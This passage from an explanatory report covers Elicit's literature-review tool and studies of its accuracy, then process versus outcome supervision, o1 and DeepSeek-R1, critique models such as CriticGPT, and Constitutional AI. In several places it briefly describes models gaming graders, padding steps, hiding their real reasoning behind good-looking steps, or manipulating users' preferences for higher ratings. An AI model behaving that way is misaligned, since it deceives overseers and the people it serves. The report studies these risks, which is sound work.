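Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, ran Elicit on the questions of four reviews that people had already completed. One asked whether vasodilators, drugs that widen blood vessels, help women having fertility treatment. Elicit handles a question like this in four steps:

1. It searches a database of over 126 million papers and picks the 500 that seem most relevant.
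2. It proposes criteria for including a study, which the user can edit. It then checks each title and abstract against every criterion, gives the study a score and keeps those above a threshold.
3. It extracts data into a table with a row for each paper and a column for each thing the user wants to know, such as the number of participants.
4. It writes a report from the table, and supports each claim with an exact quotation.

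Screening and extraction keep most of the decomposed design. Each table cell answers a small question about one paper, and a person can check and correct the answer. The search is harder to inspect. In a conventional review, a librarian writes out the exact search terms and anyone can rerun them, but Lau and Golder found Elicit's choice of 500 papers less transparent and less reproducible.

Elicit gets much of the rest of its technology from other organizations. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, says on its page *Elicit* that Elicit's paper search uses the institute's Semantic Scholar database. In 2022, Elicit was already using an OpenAI model to answer questions. In late 2025 Elicit moved its Pro, Teams and Enterprise customers to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, after comparing it with models from Google and OpenAI.

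Ought had expected smaller models to handle the individual steps. Elicit's customers can inspect the inputs and outputs of a step, but they now rely on one of the strongest general models available for the work within it.

The Research Agent moves further from the fixed sequence, because the model, rather than Elicit's designers, chooses how to divide the work. Elicit (2025) introduced it in December for questions that academic papers alone cannot answer. It asks the user clarifying questions, writes a plan and carries it out. If the question divides into independent parts, such as several competing drugs, the agent can give them to sub-agents, up to ten at a time. The user can open each sub-agent's session to see its work.

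### How accurate it is

Lau and Golder ran their tests in February and March 2025. They counted how many of the relevant studies Elicit found and kept, and compared this with the original searches.

| Subject of the review | Elicit | Original searches |
|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 16 of 58 (28%) | 56 of 58 (97%) |
| Cost-effectiveness of promoting exercise | 13 of 51 (25%) | 50 of 51 (98%) |
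| Vasodilators in fertility treatment | 36 of 52 (69%) | 48 of 52 (92%) |
| Breast reconstruction | 16 of 45 (36%) | 41 of 45 (91%) |

On average, Elicit found 39.5% of the relevant studies, far too few for a systematic review, which is supposed to find nearly all of them. But it also found 11 studies that the original reviewers had missed, so it was useful as a second search.

Elicit left out 125 studies that the original reviews had included. The first step, which produced the list of 500, missed 91 of them, and screening rejected the other 34. Semantic Scholar contained 76 of those 91, so the main problem was how Elicit chose papers from that database. Screening also kept nine papers published before 2015 despite an explicit rule against them. It rejected a breast reconstruction study that met every criterion, because the study scored 4.8 and the threshold required more than 4.8.

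Lau and Golder also reported that 41.8% of Elicit's results were relevant, compared with 7.55% for the original searches. This comparison is biased in Elicit's favor, because they counted its results after screening and the original results before screening. In the vaping review, Elicit's unscreened list of 500 contained 27 studies known to be relevant, or 5.4%. The original search did better, at 14.7%.

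Two other independent tests of data extraction used Elicit as it was in summer 2024. In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025) gave Elicit and ChatGPT 30 papers and the same carefully written prompts. Elicit found 92% of the relevant data and ChatGPT 89%, a difference that chance could explain. On each review's main outcome, the hardest item, Elicit scored 77% and ChatGPT 80%. Two people normally extract the data, and they suggested that an AI tool could do the second person's extraction, leaving that person to resolve disagreements between the tool and the first person.

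A less favourable study, *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025), compared Elicit's extractions from 20 clinical trials with those of trained reviewers. Elicit left out something important in 45.7% of comparisons, and it did so for the effects of the treatment in 19 of the 20 trials. It gave different or wrong information in only 4.3% of comparisons. The other study also found incorrect data in about 4% of Elicit's extractions. Someone checking Elicit's tables should therefore look for omissions as well as errors.

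Elicit's own figures are much higher. In May 2026 Elicit reported finding 95% of relevant papers across 994 reviews from Cochrane, a respected publisher of medical reviews. It also reported scores of 97% and 99% for its two stages of screening and 96% for extraction. Two of Lau and Golder's four reviews were also from Cochrane, and for those Elicit had kept 69% and 36% of the relevant studies. Better models and a year of work on the search probably explain part of the gap, but an outside group would need to repeat the test to show how much. In October 2026, Elicit still described its support for the search step of a systematic review as partial.

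Written reports are harder to get right than tables. In Elicit's *Evaluating Claude Opus 4.5*, the model extracted data with 96.5% accuracy, but only 62% of the claims in its reports were well supported. The 62% was still a significant improvement on the best earlier model.

### From academic papers to drug development

Ought had always meant to expand beyond literature reviews. In 2022 it planned to help researchers think of new directions, find criticisms and identify collaborators. After that, it hoped to expand into journalism, think tanks, policy and any other work where tasks are vague or results take a long time.

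In February 2025 Elicit raised another $22 million, at a $100 million valuation, to expand beyond academic research. It argued that AI might reshape the world economy as early as 2027 and that institutions lacked the tools to make decisions about this. It reported more than 400,000 users a month, twice the 2023 figure. Its home page now mentions "over 5 million researchers" but gives no time period, so the number may include everyone who has ever tried it.

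The Research Agent now searches company announcements, patents and regulators' documents as well as papers. *Introducing Routines* (Annamalai, 2026) describes the latest addition, which repeats a piece of research every day or week and updates the user's documents. The range of tasks has therefore grown much as Ought planned, but the customers Elicit describes come mostly from the drug industry. When Elicit launched the full version of the agent in August 2026, it cited a manager at a large drug company who uses the agent to estimate market sizes and compare competing products. Another customer, the drug developer Formation Bio, feeds Elicit's findings into its own AI platform.

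Drug development fits Ought's original argument better than this commercial work might suggest. A company can run only a few trials and may wait years for the results, so it has good reason to pay for advice whose reasoning it can check. But the agent's most thorough setting is available only on the two highest plans, and the free plan includes only the fastest. Elicit says the thorough setting is more likely to detect, for example, that several papers report on the same patients and so provide less evidence than they seem to.

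### The answers Ought gave in 2022

Ought promised to monitor and restrict misuse. It also told questioners in the 2022 session that misuse was easier to deal with than alignment, because misuse resembles problems people already face.

When a questioner suggested that Elicit might be safe because it only gave advice, Ought replied that there is little difference between giving advice and acting for AI as capable as people. Its long-term case for safety depended instead on supervising each part of a system separately. That case is weaker for today's Elicit because a general model that handles several steps may make the same kind of mistake in all of them, and the company that trained the model, not Elicit, decides what it learns to do.

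Another questioner worried about confirmation bias, since a better search tool makes it easier to find studies that support what one already believes. Ought distinguished people who end up with one-sided evidence by accident from people who look for it on purpose. For the first group, Elicit showed possible critiques of a paper, meaning other papers that had reached different conclusions, and it did not rank papers higher for being widely cited. Ought also pointed out that its first users were professional researchers, who care about careful reasoning. Ought admitted that Elicit might help the second group slightly more than other tools did at the time, but expected this advantage to disappear. It also thought better tools would help people expose misleading arguments.

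The point about professional researchers was reasonable in 2022 but applies to fewer of Elicit's customers now. One example from the August 2026 launch is a strategy adviser who uses the agent to help clients answer competitors' claims and develop scientifically defensible positions. The adviser may be scrupulous, but clients in that situation already prefer a particular conclusion.

### Who supplied whom

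Capabilities have flowed mainly from the leading laboratories to Elicit, which pays for their models, tests each new release and passes the improvements on to its customers. Data from its largest customers does not seem to reach the laboratories, since Elicit's *Competitive intelligence for science* promises these customers that its model suppliers will neither keep their data nor train on it. Researchers at OpenAI used Elicit to read papers in 2023, which may have saved them some time, but that is a much smaller contribution than a new training method.

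Elicit now sells its search to other developers, whose AI agents can call it directly. In *Comparing Elicit to Web Search APIs*, Prasad (2026) reports that Elicit found 60.3% of the relevant papers on a biomedical test, compared with 40.3% for the best of four general web search services. Prasad works for Elicit, and all the relevant documents were academic papers, Elicit's speciality. If the result holds up, general agents could become better at biology by using Elicit, but only for as long as their developers paid for the service.

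The laboratories also compete with Elicit. Anthropic supplies Elicit's models and has its own research product, Claude Science, while OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer deep research. Elicit asked 17 PhD-level researchers to compare reports on 29 questions in their fields, and they rated Elicit's reports above those from the three deep research products. The extraction test with ChatGPT is less encouraging for Elicit, because the general chatbot did about as well once someone had written good prompts for it. Elicit's advantage there was convenience, since it could process all the papers at once, while the researchers had to start a new ChatGPT chat for each one.

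The best evidence that Elicit adds something to the models it buys comes from Elicit's *BioDecisionBench*, a set of 40 tasks based on real failures of reasoning in the life sciences. One task concerns studies suggesting that cancer patients live longer if they get immunotherapy earlier in the day. Elicit's agent found that in one study the effect vanished when the cut-off for "early" moved from 3:48 to 3:18 p.m., but Claude Opus 5 did not. Overall, Elicit scored 76.6%, compared with 68.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 66.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

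The agent has one model write an answer, a second criticise it using a guide to common errors, and the first revise it. In preliminary tests without the last two steps, Elicit did no better than its rivals. This suggests that a well-designed process can still improve on a strong model, as Ought had hoped. But Elicit wrote both the test and the guide, and it chose the tasks because they involved errors of reasoning, so the guide may have prepared the agent for this particular test. A laboratory could also easily copy the three steps. Elicit plans to publish the tasks, and if laboratories use them to improve their own models, the benchmark may contribute more directly to general AI than anything in the product.

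## Grading reasoning steps and the rise of reasoning models

In April 2022, Ought argued for supervising a system's process rather than its outcomes, but it had no experiment comparing the two. A DeepMind team published one that November in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022). The team chose school mathematics, where a program can check the answer and a person can check every step.

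### A right answer from a wrong step

Suppose a model has to solve √(x² + 9) = 3 and writes:

1. The square root of x² + 9 is x + 3.
2. So x + 3 = 3.
3. So x = 0.

The answer is right, but step 1 is wrong, because the square root of a sum is not the sum of the square roots. The mistake happens not to affect the answer here, but if the right-hand side were 5, the same method would give x = 2, when the correct solutions are 4 and −4.

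Under outcome supervision, a developer checks only the final answer. A solution that reaches the right answer despite a mistake in its first step gets full marks, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake. Under process supervision, a person or another model checks each step and would mark the first one wrong.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the two kinds of reward roughly like this:

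- Outcome reward: R = 1 if the final answer is correct, and 0 if it isn't.
- Process reward: R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where r_t is the reward for step t.

Outcome rewards are easy to compute when a program can check the answer, but they don't show which step went wrong. Process rewards locate the error, but someone has to mark each step, and a model can easily exploit a badly designed reward. For example, if every correct step earned a point, a model could raise its score by padding its solutions with trivial steps.

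### From step scores to a choice among solutions

A developer has no answer key for a new problem, so both methods can use a reward model to judge solutions. An outcome reward model learns from final answers and estimates the chance that a whole solution is right. A process reward model learns from marked steps and estimates the chance that each step is right. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, OpenAI's study of the two methods, multiplied these chances to get a score for the whole solution:

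score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T.

If a process reward model gave the three steps above probabilities of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.9, the solution would score about 0.04. Another solution might square both sides to get x² + 9 = 9, then x² = 0, then x = 0. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99, it would score 0.94. Best-of-n sampling would then pick the second solution, although checking the final answers would not distinguish them.

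Multiplying the step scores slightly favours short solutions. A solution with five steps at 0.98 each scores 0.90, while one with twenty such steps scores 0.67. Taking the lowest step score instead would avoid this, but it did no better in OpenAI's tests.

### DeepMind's comparison on grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. In their most outcome-based method, they gave the model five worked examples and had it write 96 solutions to each training problem. They kept the solutions with correct answers, trained the model to imitate them, and repeated the cycle. In the process-based method, they trained the model to imitate complete solutions written by people.

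They measured how often the final answer was wrong. They also had people look for mistakes in solutions whose final answer was right, because an answer key can't catch those.

| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitated human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
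| Rewarded for final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitated human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitated human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

With majority voting, the two kinds of training gave almost equally accurate answers. The outcome-based method needed far less labelling, just a number for each question rather than a full solution. But the reasoning behind its correct answers contained mistakes much more often. In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice on every outing and goes out three times a day, and the model had to calculate how many masks he uses every two days. It correctly worked out six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled six to get the right answer, 12.

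The outcome reward model was trained only on whether solutions ended in the right answer. Surprisingly, its judgements agreed with people's step labels 85% of the time, but with labels based on the final answer only 77% of the time. The researchers suspected that it was easier for the model to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer itself. When they used reinforcement learning to train the five-example model against an outcome reward model rather than directly on final answers, the share of right answers with a wrong step in the reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

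These error rates are rough, because raters checked only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The 3.5% in the last row would be 0.5% if both raters had to find a mistake and 6.5% if one was enough, so it is not clearly better than the 4.4% above it. The difference between the first two rows is more convincing, since the outcome-based method did worse under either rule.

Uesato and colleagues concluded that outcome feedback suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and that process feedback suits most others. They also argued that process feedback is safer because it gives systems less incentive to interfere with their own feedback. An assistant that learns from users' overall satisfaction might nudge them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action by itself, the assistant gets no reward for changing their later preferences.

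Word problems could not test this because a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding correct answers also encourages sound steps. Manipulating a user, by contrast, may be what produces a high rating. The researchers also warned that the steps a model writes may not be the reasoning that produced its answer, since most of that reasoning happens inside the network.

### "Let's Verify Step by Step"

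DeepMind's process reward model was trained on fewer than 10,000 marked steps. OpenAI collected about 800,000, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, and released them as the PRM800K dataset. The problems came from MATH, a much harder set than GSM8K, and a version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions. Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. For most of the project, they stopped at the first negative step.

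Lightman and colleagues then tested the reward models on 500 problems kept out of training. GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each, and the process reward model chose a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than a majority vote, and the process model's lead grew as the number of solutions increased. On the easiest problems, the outcome model got a little worse with more solutions because it rated some of the extra wrong ones too highly.

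The process model also did best on 234 questions from science and mathematics exams too recent to be in GPT-4's training data. With 100 solutions to choose from, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for majority voting.

One problem asked for a simpler form of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. GPT-4 solved it about once in a thousand attempts, so 1,860 attempts had roughly an 84% chance of including a correct solution. The process reward model picked out a correct one, a long chain of trigonometric identities ending in −√3. The reward model was less reliable on subtle counting. In another problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, Bob moves a random ball back, and the solver must find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. GPT-4's solution counted five ways for this to happen when there are ten, and the reward model accepted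 it.

The main comparison was not entirely fair, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. Repeating it with human labels would have cost too much, so Lightman and colleagues used their best process model to label solutions for training much smaller models. When trained on identical solutions, the small process models still outperformed the small outcome models at every amount of data. The researchers thought this explained why DeepMind had found so little difference in final answers. In their view, a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and the advantage appears only with more step labels.

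They also studied which solutions to label. A reward model learns little from an obviously bad solution, so they looked for solutions that the current model rated highly but that reached the wrong answer. The model must have scored at least one step incorrectly in each. In the small-scale tests, choosing mostly such solutions (a form of active learning) made each label about 2.6 times as useful as choosing at random.

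This trick depends on already knowing the right answer. OpenAI also showed its labellers the final answers, to help them notice their own misunderstandings. The experiment therefore showed that marking steps makes a better reward model, but it did not test the case where nobody knows the answer, which matters most for scalable oversight.

### The "negative alignment tax"

OpenAI presented the result as good news for safety. InstructGPT had at first lost some ability on academic tests, a loss known as an alignment tax. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the new work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics, because the safer method also performs better. Lightman and colleagues hoped this would encourage more developers to use the method, and expected wider use to have good side effects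 for alignment.

The performance half of the claim is well supported within mathematics, but it leaves out the cost of the labels. A program could produce the outcome labels for almost nothing, while people had to make 800,000 judgements to produce the process labels. A company with a fixed budget might get more from spending the money for process labels elsewhere.

The case for a safety benefit is much weaker. OpenAI's announcement described training a model by rewarding each correct step, and said that this directly trains the model to reason in ways people endorse. But in the experiment, only the reward model learned from step labels. The researchers used it to choose among solutions GPT-4 had already written, and deliberately did not use it to train GPT-4 with reinforcement learning. They therefore had no evidence about how a model would behave after being trained on a step grader's rewards.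 Some safety researchers now advise against directly rewarding a model's visible reasoning, because the model may learn to write steps that look good but hide the reasoning that actually guides it.

A negative tax is also a fragile reason to adopt a safety method. A company that uses process supervision because it gives better results has reason to drop it when another method works better.

### The mathematics researchers and o1

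OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the company used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to use its chain of thought well, and that o1 placed among the top 500 US students on a qualifying exam for the country's mathematical olympiad. In a talk with nearly the same title, *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), three OpenAI researchers described a model that had learned to break problems into smaller steps and correct its own errors. Ought had wanted people to design and supervise such steps, but o1 learned to choose them itself.

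The clearest link between o1 and the work on process supervision is shared staff. OpenAI's credits for o1 name 21 "foundational contributors" to the reasoning research. Four of them, Hunter Lightman, Karl Cobbe, Vineet Kosaraju and Ilya Sutskever, had written *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Two more had helped assemble its mathematical training text, and Francis Song had worked on DeepMind's comparison. The credits also list Uesato among the people who evaluated o1 for safety, and they include Maja Trebacz, Nat McAleese and Mia Glaese, who had worked on GopherCite and Sparrow at DeepMind.

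The projects also shared the goal of better mathematical reasoning, and mathematics remained a testing ground after o1. Scientific American (2025) reports that a few months before the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, three people at OpenAI set out to train a model that could reason for hours and write proofs for the Olympiad's problems. They hoped the model would also learn to handle ambiguity in other difficult tasks.

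None of this establishes that o1 learned from step labels, and Lightman's account suggests a break with the earlier work. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an interview from the time of the release, he said he had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics. His group had built several "bespoke systems", but a model trained with the new method scored higher than all of them. When Lightman read its reasoning, he saw it stop, notice that something was wrong and go back to try another approach. He had never expected a model that predicts one token at a time to do this.

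Noam Brown, who had earlier built poker-playing AI, gave a similar explanation. The team had often discussed how to make a model backtrack and correct itself. They tried simply letting it think for longer, at least as a baseline, and these abilities appeared almost on their own. Brown liked the approach because it was clean and easy to scale. In this account, the abilities came from reinforcement learning and time to think rather than from a grader for each step.

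The interview doesn't establish whether process supervision contributed to o1. OpenAI kept most of the training method secret and hid o1's full chain of thought from users, partly for competitive reasons. The researchers could have used a process reward model to produce training data or choose among solutions without mentioning it. Their years of work on mathematics must also have given them tests, data and experience that were useful whichever reward they used. But OpenAI documented WebGPT's influence on ChatGPT's browser, and there is no comparable statement that process supervision influenced o1. The evidence that people and know-how carried over to o1 is much stronger than the evidence that the method did.

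### What DeepSeek found

DeepSeek gave a far fuller account of its own reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The first, R1-Zero, learned to reason without human demonstrations or step labels. A program rewarded it for the right final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. For coding problems, the program ran the model's code on tests.

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training algorithm compared each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

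advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Ignoring the format reward, suppose four of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then makes everything in a right answer more likely, including any faulty steps, and everything in a wrong answer less likely. It relies on faulty steps appearing more often in wrong answers over many thousands of questions.

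This crude signal was enough to raise R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam, from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives. In one solution it wrote "Wait, wait" and started re-evaluating the problem. The finished R1 scored 79.8%, about the same as o1.

DeepSeek had tried process reward models and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts, for three reasons:

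- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Models may not label steps well enough, and people cannot label enough of them.
- A model under training learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and retraining the reward model to fix them costs more computing power.

DeepSeek added that its failures did not prove the approach was unworkable. They also don't contradict *Let's Verify Step by Step*, because the two projects compared different things. OpenAI compared two learned reward models and used them only to select among finished solutions. DeepSeek avoided both kinds of learned reward model for reasoning tasks and trained against a program that was very hard to exploit. A process reward model can be better at identifying correct solutions and still be a poor target for thousands of rounds of training.

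Rewarding final answers seems to have worked only with models that were already strong. DeepSeek got no meaningful improvement on AIME when it tried the method on two of its own smaller models, and succeeded only with larger ones. Uesato and colleagues had seen something similar in 2022. An earlier group's 6-billion-parameter model, trained with the same method, got 89% of GSM8K wrong, compared with 23.5% for DeepMind's much stronger model. Step labels may therefore have seemed more necessary in 2023 than they turned out to be.

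R1 is also a small counterexample to the negative alignment tax. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and found that this slightly lowered performance. The company accepted the loss because people preferred reasoning they could read.

Other developers could copy DeepSeek's recipe wherever a program or another model could grade the final result, and OpenAI's deep research was also trained on grades for complete answers. Training on graded final results, the method that spread most visibly in 2025, was close to the one Ought had warned against.

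### Checking proofs without an answer key

Final-answer rewards are of little use for proofs, because the statement to be proved is given from the start and only the steps matter. DeepSeek therefore returned to checking reasoning steps ten months after R1, in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025).

DeepSeek trained one model to find faults in proofs, much as a critique model does. Such a verifier can invent faults, so a further check, called meta-verification, tested whether the reported faults were real. DeepSeek then rewarded a proof-writing model for writing good proofs and for finding and fixing problems before submitting its work. As the proofs got harder to judge, DeepSeek used more computing power to verify them and trained the verifier on these new labels, without asking people to mark the proofs. The resulting model did very well on competition mathematics.

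A proof checker such as Lean offers a stricter alternative. It accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules, so there is no learned grader to exploit. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a wide range of new results from an internal model, and the company also published Lean versions of proofs. Checking proofs this way achieves one aim of process supervision, because nobody has to trust the model that found them, but it doesn't show that step rewards helped the model find them.

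Where no proof checker is available, researchers have mostly replaced human step labels with automatic ones. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a common method. Stop a solution after a given step, have a model finish it N times, and calculate

step score = number of attempts that reach the known right answer / N.

This removes the expense that made PRM800K hard to repeat, but the label now measures how likely a step is to lead to the right answer, not whether a person would endorse it. Human endorsement was the main safety reason for supervising steps. In the example with √(x² + 9) = 3, most attempts that continue from the false first step will still arrive at x = 0. If seven out of eight do, the false step scores 0.875, even though a human labeller would have rejected it.

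A strong general model can also grade the steps. The model in *PRISM* (2026) gives each step +1, 0 or −1, nearly the same scale that OpenAI's labellers used. It gives 0 to correct but trivial steps, so padding gets no credit. It gives −1 to any step that depends on an earlier mistake.

Training on such marks still carries the risk that DeepSeek described. *VeriGate* (2026) takes it as settled that process supervision is useful and focuses on adding step scores without losing the reliability of a final-answer check. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead rewards a model only for judging correctly whether a whole solution is right. The model still gets better at checking individual steps in its own reasoning, because this helps it reach the right verdict. DeepMind's outcome reward model had shown a similar tendency four years earlier.

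Step grading has progressed less outside mathematics. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that research on process reward models still concentrates on formal reasoning, where logic alone can settle whether a step is right. It extends the method to retrieval-augmented generation, where a step can be logically valid but unsupported by the retrieved documents. Its reward model therefore checks both the logic and the evidence, which brings step grading closer to the work of WebGPT's labellers.

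For AI systems that do scientific research, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) ranks a learned score for a reasoning step well below a runnable check, such as executing the code. It also ranks a model's account of its own reasoning low, because earlier research found that language models cannot reliably correct themselves without outside feedback. Ought had hoped to use process supervision for policy and long-term planning, where there is usually no such check to run.

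## From critiques for human judges to automated graders

When no program can check a model's work, people have to, and they miss mistakes. OpenAI's alignment team wanted a critique model to point out possible mistakes so that a person only had to decide whether each one was real. The method assumes that confirming a mistake is easier than finding it.

### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested model-written critiques on summaries that each covered one aspect of a text. One summary, meant to describe a story's setting, placed it in a medieval kingdom. The critique gave the correct setting, a video game.

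The team collected its data in rounds. Labellers first wrote summaries, and a model learned to imitate them. Labellers then described flaws in the model's summaries and wrote better versions. Once the model could write critiques, labellers judged whether the critiques were valid and helpful. One model learned all these tasks by imitation, so it could use what it had learned from summarizing when it wrote critiques.

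The researchers then asked labellers to list every flaw they could find in a summary, and showed some of them eight of the model's critiques. The assisted labellers found about 50% more flaws. The share of the model's summaries in which labellers found a flaw rose from 54% without help to 78% with it, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

A labeller who accepts every suggestion will also find more "flaws", so the team asked people to write misleading summaries, each with a well-hidden flaw. Assisted labellers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted labellers. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the assisted labellers' critiques valid, and 73% of the unassisted labellers', so the extra flaws were mostly real. But most were minor. People also need only about ten minutes to judge such a summary, so the experiment did not test work that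 is too hard for people to check.

### Flaws a model detects but does not explain

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the model's critiques covered every flaw it could detect. They had the model write two summaries and chose between them in two ways. The first method used the model's estimate of the probability that each summary was flawed. The second used the model's critique of each summary, with a person judging how serious the criticism was. If the first method selects better summaries than the second, the model is detecting flaws that its critiques leave out.

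Models were better at judging which summaries had flaws than at writing critiques that identified them, and this gap did not shrink in larger models. On six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions, the critiques did better. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) interpreted the gap on summaries as a sign that models can detect problems they can't or don't articulate. It also mentioned a more mundane explanation, that a model might recognise the style of a labeller whose summaries often had flaws and mark a summary down without finding a specific flaw.

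In either case, a developer who only wants a better model can train on the probability and ignore the critique, but a person supervising the model needs the critique because the probability alone gives them nothing to check.

### CriticGPT and the planted bugs

Two years later OpenAI applied the idea to computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to review code that ChatGPT had written. A labeller may not be able to tell whether an obscure fault reported by a critic is real, so the team solved this by having contractors insert known bugs into the code.

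Each contractor edited ChatGPT's code to add a subtle bug and described it as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then ranked three model-written critiques and their own description. Knowing where the bug was made it easy to see which critiques had caught it. The critic was then trained on these rankings with ordinary RLHF. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

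A longer critique is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include invented ones. To control this, the team generated 28 critiques of each program and kept the one with the highest

score = reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised.

Suppose one critique covers two passages and the reward model gives it 1.0, while a second covers four passages and gets 0.7. With λ at 0.1, the first scores higher, 1.2 to 1.1. With λ at 0.2, the second scores higher, 1.5 to 1.4. The researchers did not know which setting would produce the best training data, because testing each one would have meant repeating the entire RLHF process.

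CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. Ordinary ChatGPT also caught more than they did. On bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, people working alone invented the fewest problems but wrote the least thorough critiques, while CriticGPT was much more thorough and invented more problems. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer problems, which is the paper's best evidence for keeping a person involved.

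The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a labeller had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second reviewers without critiques gave "flawless" answers substantially lower ratings 6% of the time. But CriticGPT had flagged every answer in the first group, so comparing the two figures does not show how much a critique helps with a typical answer.

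According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the company was starting to build similar critics into its RLHF labelling. McAleese and colleagues had not tested whether this would improve ChatGPT. They assumed that catching more bugs would produce better training data, but warned that critics might give all the labellers the same new bias.

### How the human became optional

Anthropic had already taken people out of part of this process. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm, so they used 16 short written principles instead.

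In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. A program then prompts the model to identify what is harmful about its reply, and the model writes that hacking the wifi invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. The program then prompts it to rewrite the reply, and the new version advises against the idea. The team did this four times for each prompt, choosing a principle at random each time, and then trained a model to imitate the rewritten replies.

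Saunders and colleagues had also found that large models could use their own critiques to improve their summaries. But in Anthropic's tests, large models did about as well when the team skipped the critiques and simply asked for a rewrite, though small models did worse. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. One critique was that a reply about shoplifting might be too intense for young children, though nothing suggested that a child had asked. Anthropic kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent.

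In the second stage, a model read two replies and a principle and judged which reply was less harmful. It made 182,831 of these comparisons, and people supplied another 135,296 for helpfulness. Anthropic trained a reward model on both sets and used it for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than ones trained on human labels for harm. This test favoured the new method somewhat, because the crowdworkers were instructed to prefer refusals that gave a reason, while the older human labels had probably rewarded evasive ones. With too much training, the assistant began responding to most hostile prompts by telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

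Bai and colleagues wrote that their ultimate goal was to make human supervision more efficient, not to remove it. They also noted that developers who need less human feedback can more easily release models that people have hardly observed.

### How a critique becomes a training signal

By 2025, reinforcement learning had greatly improved models on problems with checkable answers, and developers wanted something similar for medicine, science and writing. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a rubric, or weighted checklist, for each question. A language model wrote the rubrics, usually from a reference answer, and another model graded the responses. The grader for OpenAI's deep research had also used rubrics for open-ended tasks.

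One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is dangerous. If an answer recommended all 780, a critic might write, "This gives the full calculated dose and does not mention the danger." The table shows how the rubric turns that criticism into a number, with a better answer, also invented, for comparison.

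| Criterion | Weight | Recommends 780 | Recommends 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Shows the steps to 780, then the safer dose | 0.7 | no | yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Explains what the blood values indicate | 0.3 | yes | no |
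| Warns against correcting too fast | 0.9 | no | yes |

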